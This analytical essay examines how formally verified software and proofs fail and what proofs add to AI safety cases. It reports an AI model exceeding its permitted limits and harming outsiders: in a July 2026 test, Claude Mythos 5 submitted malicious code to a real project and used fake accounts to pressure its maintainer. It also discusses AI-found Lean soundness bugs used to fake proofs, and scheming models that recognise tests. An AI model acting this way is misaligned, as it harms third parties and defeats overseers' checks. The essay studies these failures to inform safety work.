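AI systems can now write verified programs. In 2026, AI agents converted zlib, a common compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct, according to Lean (2026), the project behind the language. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes having another AI agent attack the new library. The agent received the code without the theorems, in case knowing about the proofs made it give up early. After more than 105 million test runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it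 had found two bugs outside that code.

The failures in this record are of four kinds: unverified neighbours, false assumptions, wrong specifications and faulty proof tools.

### Unverified neighbours

One of CompCert's bugs involved a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that can only be 0 or 1. The test should always be true, but the unverified front end treated −1 as an unsigned number, which turned it into the largest value an unsigned integer can hold and made the test false. The verified stages then correctly translated a program that already contained the error.

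In the distributed systems, 11 of the 16 bugs involved the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the disk and the network. Verdi, for instance, erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Fonseca and colleagues found all their bugs in the connecting code, specifications and helper tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines.

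Both bugs in the zlib experiment were also in unverified code. One was in the program that unpacks archives, which crashed when given a 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes, because it tried to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on. When the declared size was close to the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the size calculation wrapped round, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes for far more data.

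Cryptographic libraries have a similar history. HACL\*, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux, contains about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that most of its bugs in nine years of use were in the unverified code. Bhargavan helped develop HACL\* and now works at Cryspen, which makes a newer library called libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One of the 13 caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

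The studies of CompCert, the distributed systems and Cryspen's libraries report 37 bugs, excluding a handful of compiler crashes. Roughly two-thirds were in unverified code next to verified code. Developers can respond by extending the proof, as CompCert's main developer did after the Csmith reports by bringing the faulty number conversions into the verified portion. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, had no bugs in its connecting layer.

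### False assumptions

Verified code can fail if its proof relies on a false assumption. Verdi crashed when one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. A function generated from verified code called itself once for each missing request until it ran out of memory. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

The developers of seL4, the small core of an operating system, have published an unusually complete list of their assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C always behave as the specification requires, the first such proof they knew of for a complete general-purpose kernel. The seL4 project later extended the proof to the machine code on some processors, which removes the need to trust the compiler. It also proved that the specification implies certain security properties. The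 proofs rule out whole classes of common bugs, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they depend on these conditions:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
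- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Some devices can write to memory directly, so developers have to verify their drivers separately.

The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model. The model excludes timing, so an attacker might still learn something by measuring how long operations take. Physical attacks on attested hardware break the first condition on the list.

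With a list of a proof's assumptions, reviewers know exactly what to examine, but an assumption on the list can be wrong. Libcrux uses special processor instructions to speed up ML-DSA, one of the new post-quantum signature standards. Its proofs assume that written descriptions of what these instructions do are correct. Kobeissi found that the description of one multiplication instruction was wrong, so the proofs that depend on it are unsound.

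The version of a component that is verified may also differ from the version that runs. Cryspen's tools translate libcrux from Rust into a language suited to proofs, in 35 steps. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company, points out that nobody has verified that these steps preserve the code's meaning. A proof about the translation might therefore not hold for the original. The accuracy bounds for Max-of-4 networks have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because they don't account for rounding.

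### Wrong specifications

Distributed systems often receive the same request twice, because a client that gets no reply sends it again. If the request is "add one to the counter", the system should carry it out only once. IronFleet did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. Even so, a customer who assumed that "verified" covered it would have been mistaken.

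A test in Chapar had a simpler fault. It was supposed to check that a photo existed whenever a post said someone had uploaded it. By mistake, it checked again for the post, which it had just found, so the test could never fail.

Specifications are usually shorter than the code and so easier to review, but experts still get them wrong. Bhargavan reports that the HACL\* team twice found errors in its mathematical specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Kobeissi found a wrong constant and a missing mathematical step in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for agreeing on a secret key. Code that matched this specification exactly would not implement the standard. Bhargavan had written in February that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. An error in a specification is arguably not a bug in the code, but it means the proof is no longer a reason to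 trust that the code is correct.

Even an accurate theorem may be weaker than it sounds. One of the main theorems about the zlib conversion states that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem, though other theorems about the library rule them out. The theorem also covers only files that the library itself compressed, not the kind an attacker would send.

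Fonseca and colleagues turned their IronFleet experiment into a general test. A program randomly disables parts of the code and reruns the verifier. If a damaged version still passes, the specification does not require whatever was disabled. The program needed an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts to rediscover the IronFleet gap, depending on the function. The company with the imagined coding assistant could use the same method by deliberately weakening the command filter in various ways and checking that the proof then fails.

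### Faulty proof tools

IronFleet's build tool misread the output of the prover, the program that searches for proofs. When the prover crashed, the build tool recorded a success, so any program would then pass, even one that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues found three faults in IronFleet's tools, but none in the part that does the reasoning.

The proof checker's core has long seemed the safest part of the arrangement. The seL4 project tells readers who are worried about its proofs to worry about the listed assumptions instead. This is good advice when people write proofs honestly, because they will rarely hit a flaw in the checker by accident. It is less reassuring when someone is searching for a flaw, which AI systems made much easier in 2026.

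Lean's kernel is the small program that checks every proof. According to Lean, the project fixed a kernel bug on 22 July that a researcher had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later Ramana Kumar, whose company uses a different checker, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a number sequence. The disproof was false, but the kernel accepted it and reported no unproved axioms. A recent version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too.

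In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation of how this happened. The kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda did check that part but missed a different error, and the false proof contained an expression that got past both. Two checkers by different programmers protect well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to hit a flaw in each, but less well against someone who designs a proof to exploit both.

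*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses a bug in Lean's kernel to prove that 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the bug to "prove" any safety property. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, fixed it within about an hour of the report, but commented, "This is going to keep happening." Lean's August release notes list fixes for five soundness problems and a possible sixth. Two of these problems could have caused even the tool that the project recommends for checking untrusted proofs to accept invalid ones.

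Other proof tools have had similar problems. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a way to prove a falsehood in Rocq, formerly called Coq, the proof assistant behind Verdi and Chapar. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports a bug in a solver that people use to verify zero-knowledge systems. These bugs don't show that any existing proof is wrong. To trigger the Lean kernel bug, for example, someone had to bypass the normal way of entering definitions, which would have caught the error.

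### What changes when AI systems write the proofs

Formal proofs used to be extremely slow to write. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* credits the field's most impressive results to "years of very tedious work by very clever people". Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) recounts that by September 2026, Anthropic had announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long. Nobody has to read the proof as long as the checker works and the statement it proves is the right one.

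Easier proofs should help most with the unverified code around a proved component. The code that connects the component to the disk or network is often short, and developers left it unproved mainly because proofs took so much expert time. If AI agents can verify an entire compression library, they can presumably verify the program that unpacks its archives. They could also catch mistakes in theorems that people have proved only on paper, such as the mistake in the earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate.

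Deciding what to prove is still hard. A statement about an AI system may need pages of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them can make the theorem irrelevant. Fermat's Last Theorem is easier because it takes one line to state and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. The premises of a theorem about an AI system can also contradict each other. A theorem about "every model whose failure rate is below 1 per cent and above 2 per cent" is true whatever it concludes, because no such model exists. Rute (2025) mentions contradictory premises as one simple way an AI-written proof can look convincing when it isn't, though such tricks had been rare.

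False proofs that Lean accepts may become more common. Developers can train models by rewarding them whenever Lean accepts a proof, which also rewards any trick that makes Lean accept a false one. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of an apparently important result will fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. Both expect AI systems to find more bugs in Lean and use them to cheat, but they disagree about whether people will notice. One thinks models are improving too fast for human reviewers to keep up. The other argues that an exploit needs conspicuous code and that programmers can examine a suspicious proof in many ways, most of which would expose a fragile trick.

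With help from GPT-5.6, researchers at Trail of Bits found that Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions disagreed about one operation on text. They used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean displayed the proof as correct, but a standard command that lists a proof's axioms showed an extra one, the assumption that the compiler could be trusted.

It is safer for people to write the statement themselves and keep it where the AI system cannot change it. The checker then confirms that the AI's proof establishes exactly that statement. This prevents the AI from substituting a different statement, but people still have to know what they want. For the coding assistant, they might forbid any command that alters the audit log without approval. They would still have to decide whether the rule covers a command that fills the disk, which leaves the log unchanged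 but prevents new entries.

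## Calculating what a proof adds to overall confidence

A company with a verified filter or a flawless training record can estimate how much safer that makes its model by dividing the total risk among the routes that could lead the model to cause serious harm. A guarantee reduces the risk only on the routes it covers. For the imagined coding assistant, the routes might be tampering with its training, a bad goal learned from faulty rewards, and situations its developers never anticipated.

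### Risk as a sum over routes

Let *r*ᵢ be the probability that the model causes serious harm by route *i*, given every safeguard except the new guarantee. If the routes don't overlap, the total risk is

*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

Suppose the guarantee covers a share *c* of the risk on route *i* and holds with probability *s*. It lowers the total by

*r*ᵢ × *c* × *s*,

which can never exceed *r*ᵢ. The value of *s* depends on more than the mathematics. It has to include the chance that the software implements the theorem correctly and that the bridging premise is true.

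These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these risks for a real model. A company puts the total risk at 10 per cent, of which tampering accounts for 1 percentage point. Its guarantee covers 90 per cent of the tampering risk and holds with probability 0.99, so it lowers the total by 0.89 points, to 9.1 per cent. If tampering had accounted for 6 of the 10 points, the same guarantee would have lowered the total to about 4.7 per cent.

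| Tampering risk | Share covered (*c*) | Probability of holding (*s*) | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.99 | 9.11% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.999999 | 9.10% |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 9.00% |
| 6% | 0.9 | 0.99 | 4.65% |
| 6% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 7.03% |

Cryptographers can make the chance of a forged proof extremely small, but with a 1 per cent tampering risk, raising *s* from 0.99 to 0.999999 lowers the total risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The size of the tampering risk matters far more, and the company has to estimate it from tests, past incidents and judgement. Two reviewers could therefore agree about every line of the proof and still differ sixfold in their estimates of its value.

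The share *c* is a share of risk, not of the number of cases. The coding assistant's filter may cover much less than 99 per cent of the risk, because a misaligned assistant would look for commands the filter misses. Attackers also adapt. In the example with 6 points of tampering risk, total risk falls only to 6.4 per cent if a third of the attackers the guarantee stops succeed by another route.

A company can also start from a target and work out how much coverage it needs. Suppose it has good evidence that its model is not scheming (secretly working against its developers), but still puts the risk from scheming at 3 per cent and wants it below 0.25 per cent. A guarantee would need *c* × *s* of at least 0.92 for scheming. No existing guarantee covers close to that share of the ways a model could scheme.

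### Chains of premises

A guarantee usually enters a safety case as one premise among several, all of which have to be true for the argument to work. Suppose the argument for the coding assistant has three:

- The company ran the declared program on the declared data (95 per cent likely).
- If so, the training produced a model that doesn't hide its mistakes (80 per cent).
- If so, the model behaves the same way for customers as it did in tests (90 per cent).

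The chance that all three premises are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 68 per cent. A perfect training record makes the first premise certain and raises the product to 72 per cent, which is the most that improving the record can achieve. Halving the doubt about the second premise instead would have raised the product to 77 per cent without any proof.

Multiplying is valid here because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. If reviewers have estimated each premise separately, they can add up the doubts instead. Doubts of 5, 20 and 10 per cent add up to 35 per cent, so the chance that all three premises hold is at least 65 per cent and at most 80 per cent, the probability of the weakest premise. Certainty about the training record would remove 5 points of doubt, raising the lower bound only to 70 per cent.

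These figures measure confidence in the safety argument, and the model may be safe even if that argument fails. The debate safety case has a similar structure, with a theorem that mainly supports one of its four claims.

### Two arguments for the same claim

Engineers often support an important claim with two separate arguments, called legs, so that the claim still has support if one of them fails. For the coding assistant, one leg might be behavioural tests and the other a proof about the filter. If each leg has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent.

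A shared assumption can remove most of this benefit. Suppose the testers and the people who wrote the filter's specification relied on the same list of ways to reach the audit log, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the list is incomplete. If that risk makes up about half of each leg's chance of being wrong, the chance that both legs are wrong is 5.3 per cent. Anthropic's evidence against pervasive misalignment has this weakness, since much of it assumes that the models lack strong covert capabilities.

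Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, built a mathematical model of an argument with one leg based on testing and another on verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they found that a second leg can support the claim completely and still lower overall confidence. This can happen when a result looks too good. If a complicated program passes a million tests without one failure, reviewers may suspect that the tests cannot detect failures, and then doubt other evidence that relied on the same definition of failure.

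A proof is most useful as a second line of evidence when it would fail for different reasons from the tests. Tests can give false confidence when the tested situations differ from real use, and so can a proof whose specification leaves something out. To keep these errors independent, a company should have different people write the specification and design the tests.

### The possibly perfect channel

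Safety engineers have a stronger result for one particular design. Some critical systems, such as those that shut down nuclear reactors, have two channels, either of which can make the system safe. It is tempting to multiply their failure rates, so that two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million. This is usually wrong, because some situations are hard for both. According to Rushby, in *architecture arguments and confidence*, a standard model gives the probability of joint failure as

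P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the same situations are difficult for both channels. Suppose all the failures occur in the hardest 1 per cent of situations, where each channel fails 10 per cent of the time. Each still fails once in 1,000 demands overall, but both fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as simple multiplication suggests.

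Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem when one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect. Channel A is ordinary, complex software that fails on a proportion *p*_A of demands. Channel B is very simple and thoroughly analysed, and *p*_B is the probability that it is imperfect. Then

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

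The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was fixed when it was built, so it doesn't depend on which demand comes up. The chance that A fails on a random demand and that B is imperfect is therefore *p*_A × *p*_B. This is an upper bound on the system's chance of failure because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

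Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation. Meeting the specification is not enough, because the specification may be flawed. A proof therefore lowers *p*_B, but not to zero. The company still has to allow for the kinds of failure that other verified software has had.

This result suits a proved component that can block harm while the model is running. Suppose the coding assistant tries to alter the audit log without approval in one session out of 10,000, and a small verified program rejects any such command that lacks an approval code. If there is a 1 per cent chance that this program is imperfect, the chance of an unapproved change is at most one in a million per session. The 99 per cent filter could not serve as channel B, because it is known to be imperfect. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*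 (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but such a channel must be unlikely ever to fail in the lifetime of all the systems that use it.

The result doesn't apply to a proved fact about training data, because a certificate that the data contained no forbidden documents will not stop the assistant if it starts to alter the log. The certificate can make some causes of bad behaviour less likely, so it should be used in the route formula or in a chain of premises.

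The bound per session can also give a false impression of the risk over a year. In a million sessions, the assistant would make about 100 attempts. There is a 99 per cent chance that the program is perfect and stops them all. Otherwise it might stop none, so the chance of at least one unapproved change during the year is up to 1 per cent. If a single change could be catastrophic, the company would need a *p*_B of about one in ten million to meet the limit in the 2024 sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and nobody could justify that much confidence in a specification.

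A misaligned model poses a further problem that reactor engineers don't face. The multiplication assumes that A fails equally often whether or not B is imperfect. An assistant that looked for gaps in the program and attacked only after finding one would break this assumption. If it always attacked when a gap existed and never otherwise, the chance of harm would be 1 per cent, however rarely it misbehaved in tests against a sound program. Testers can partly correct for this by deliberately leaving gaps in the program and measuring how often the assistant uses them.

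Using the bound also requires knowing *p*_A and *p*_B. In practice, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a reviewer's beliefs about the two are linked. If the company is careless, both the assistant and the program are probably worse than expected. Suppose the company is equally likely to be careful, with a *p*_A of one in 10,000 and a *p*_B of 0.1 per cent, or careless, with a *p*_A of one in 100 and a *p*_B of 10 per cent. Multiplying the two averages gives a risk of about one in 3,900. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives the correct risk, about one in 2,000.

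*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) removes the need to estimate this link, but its bounds are more pessimistic. To illustrate, suppose a reviewer is 99 per cent sure that *p*_A is at most one in 1,000, and 99 per cent sure that *p*_B is at most 1 per cent. The product of those limits is one in 100,000. But the reviewer might be wrong about both at once, and if both probabilities could then be as high as 1, the average risk could be as high as about one in 100.

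### Combining a proof with test results

After *n* independent trials without a failure, testing alone supports a failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, or one in 1,000 after 3,000 trials. But a system that failed at that rate would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000 trials, so a clean record is weak evidence that the system will run without failure for much longer than it was tested.

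A proof can improve on this by giving people reason to believe that a component never fails. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that belief with test results. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior belief about how likely each possible failure rate is, and few reviewers could defend all of those beliefs. The conservative version needs only one or two prior beliefs and assumes the worst about the rest.

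Let θ be the reviewer's prior probability that the component is perfect. If it isn't, suppose that it fails at some rate *q*. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next trial fails is

(1 − θ) *q* (1 − *q*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

The reviewer uses whichever *q* makes this largest. If *q* were very high, the component would almost certainly have failed during testing, and if *q* were very low, it would hardly ever fail. When perfection is fairly likely to begin with, the worst value is slightly above 1/*n*. The results depend heavily on θ:

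| Prior chance of perfection (θ) | Worst-case chance that the next trial fails | After 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6/*n* | 1 in 1,100 |
| 50% | 0.28/*n* | 1 in 11,000 |
| 90% | 0.039/*n* | 1 in 77,000 |

The advantage is greatest over long periods. With θ at 90 per cent, the chance of any failure in the next 3,000 trials is at most 2.6 per cent, and the chance of any failure ever is at most 10 per cent. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives this possibility of a lifetime without failures as one reason to consider perfection. It also proposes estimating the chance of perfection from experience with similar earlier systems.

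For a small access-control program, a reviewer could defend a fairly high θ, given how well the proved parts of other software have performed. For a language model with billions of weights, the chance that it will never misbehave is close to zero, so conservative inference adds little to testing. The tests must also resemble real use, and a model that recognises them may behave differently elsewhere.

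Reviewers cannot put a number on every doubt. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask them to search deliberately for "defeaters", reasons why an argument might be wrong even though its evidence is sound, and to resolve them or record them as remaining doubts. For the coding assistant's access-control program, one defeater is the command that fills the disk instead of altering the log. If the specification had overlooked that command, no value of θ would help, so reviewers should search for defeaters before doing the calculation.

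### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to do far more than support one premise. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving AI systems a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the system's actions meet the specification. The verifier could produce a proof that they do, or a proven limit on the risk. In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro make the bolder claim that controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires provably safe systems.

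Critics with experience of formal methods reply that proofs apply to symbols, and that the world is much harder to describe. NASA engineers formally checked the software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain internal errors would not make the program fail, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. With those figures, the route formula implies that perfectly verified software would reduce the chance of failure from 50 to 40 per cent.

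Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless is harder still, because it would require a model of the sequence's effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified bacterium. Even with a perfect model, researchers would need detailed data about the body's initial state, which they cannot collect.

Defenders of the programme reply that nobody made the proposal these objections criticise. They want to prove narrower claims that do not require simulating a human body, for example that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens, that nobody can log in to a machine without valid credentials, or that an AI chip stops working outside a permitted area.

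This is a good answer to the charge that the proofs are impossible, but it makes them less valuable. A synthesiser that blocks listed sequences reduces the danger only from those sequences, so *c* depends on how much of the danger comes from known pathogens. The coding assistant's filter is limited in the same way, because it covers only commands in a fixed format. The critics are right that nobody can currently prove that an AI system will cause no harm in the physical world, but a narrow proof can still remove part of the risk, as the defenders argue. The two sides disagree most about the size of that part, which cannot be determined by proof.

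Another objection is that people who use a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the system answering them is the one described in the proof. Attested hardware solves only part of this problem. The critics also expected AI to help with writing proofs well before it could help with modelling the world. So far they have been right, since AI systems now produce long proofs while people still struggle to decide what those proofs should establish.

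Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with large general-purpose networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for more modest software. Their broader complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash when they tested it. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise the safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

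Training records and limits on poisoning partly answer this complaint, because they provide evidence about how the developer built the model. A company has to choose its noise level before training with differential privacy, and it has to commit to its data in advance if it wants a credible training record. But a certificate can easily become paper safety too, if the company proves that it followed its training plan and never examines whether the plan was sensible.

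This worry applies to any proof in a safety case. A reader who learns that forging the training record would take 2¹²⁸ attempts may feel more confident in the whole argument, although the total risk has fallen only from 10 to 9.1 per cent. The company may also focus on what it can prove and neglect larger risks. Developers could guard against both problems by stating *r*ᵢ, *c* and *s* next to every guarantee, with the evidence for each. The estimates would be rough, but they would show how little the total depends on the proof.

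Those who favour narrow proofs can reply that ordinary tests also have a weakness, because the value of a clean result depends on how a misaligned model would behave in the test. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is scheming, and an aligned model passes the tests 99 per cent of the time. If a scheming model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of scheming to about 1 per cent. If a scheming model would recognise the tests and pass 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 9.2 per cent.

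A proof doesn't depend on the model's cooperation in this way. If every training step matches the record, that rules out the hypothesis that someone secretly replaced the weights, however clever the person or the model. A proof that a network never produces a certain output for any input in a certain region also holds for inputs an adversary chooses from that region. Proofs have this advantage over testing only for hypotheses that contradict the exact statement proved. A perfect record is compatible with the hypothesis that the declared training taught the model to scheme, so it doesn't change the probability of that hypothesis.

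### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

We can use a real failure to check which guarantees would have helped. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several AI models on a cybersecurity challenge that required them to find protected data on a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs.

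In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools and added more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 such additions. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They suspect the cause was training that favoured completing tasks,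 but they had little information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

If they are right, most of the guarantees in a training-based safety case would not have helped predict the incident. Anthropic could have had a record showing that it trained Mythos 5 exactly as declared. Differential privacy or voting could have shown that no small group of records was responsible, and that might well have been true. A proof that a filter had removed every document about hacking real people would not have covered what the model learned from its rewards. These guarantees all address tampering or specific bad data, and nothing suggests that either caused the incident. In the route formula, *r*ᵢ for this failure was on a route where *c* was zero.

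Proofs about the network itself would not have helped either. Existing methods cannot handle a model of this size, and nobody has a formal definition of "a real person outside the test". Debate might have helped a little, since Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad reasoning. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers also use such files. A critic could have pointed this out. But no theorem about debate guarantees that one would have, or that a judge would have agreed, and nobody has tested debate on this behaviour.

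The available warning was empirical. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released but sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task. The July challenge had many obstacles, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

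Ordinary testing was also well suited to catching a failure this common. If a model misbehaves in 21 per cent of runs (9 of 43), a tester who watches 20 independent runs has a 99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The real runs were not fully independent, however, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Misbehaviour in one run could therefore make it more likely in another, which the 3/*n* rule would not allow for.

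One kind of guarantee could have prevented the harm without predicting it, a small gateway that blocks any connection the test doesn't need. This is the case that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, with the model as channel A and the gateway as channel B. Taking the model's rate of misbehaviour as 21 per cent per run, and using invented figures for the gateway, the bound gives:

| Gateway | Chance that it is imperfect | Limit on the chance of unsanctioned action per run |
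|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21% |
| Ordinary | 10% | 2.1% |
| Formally verified | 1% | 0.2% |

The ordinary gateway achieves nine-tenths of the possible reduction, and the proof adds most of the rest. But AISI had no such gateway because it had decided to allow open internet access, which it considered necessary for realistic tests. It did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. A proof about the network controls would have shown only that they allowed exactly what AISI had chosen to allow.

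It would also have been hard to specify what the gateway should block. The models needed the internet to download tools, and even a download request can carry information out of the test. A stricter gateway might lead a persistent model to attack the gateway or the machines around it. None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's secure environment in July, but they had less reason to because the internet was open. The 21 per cent figure therefore might not apply to a model whose usual routes were blocked.

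UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) later concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The follow-up results support this. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, compared with 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer models were also much more likely to recognise that the scenarios were testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. A working gateway would stop an attack whether or not the improvement was real.
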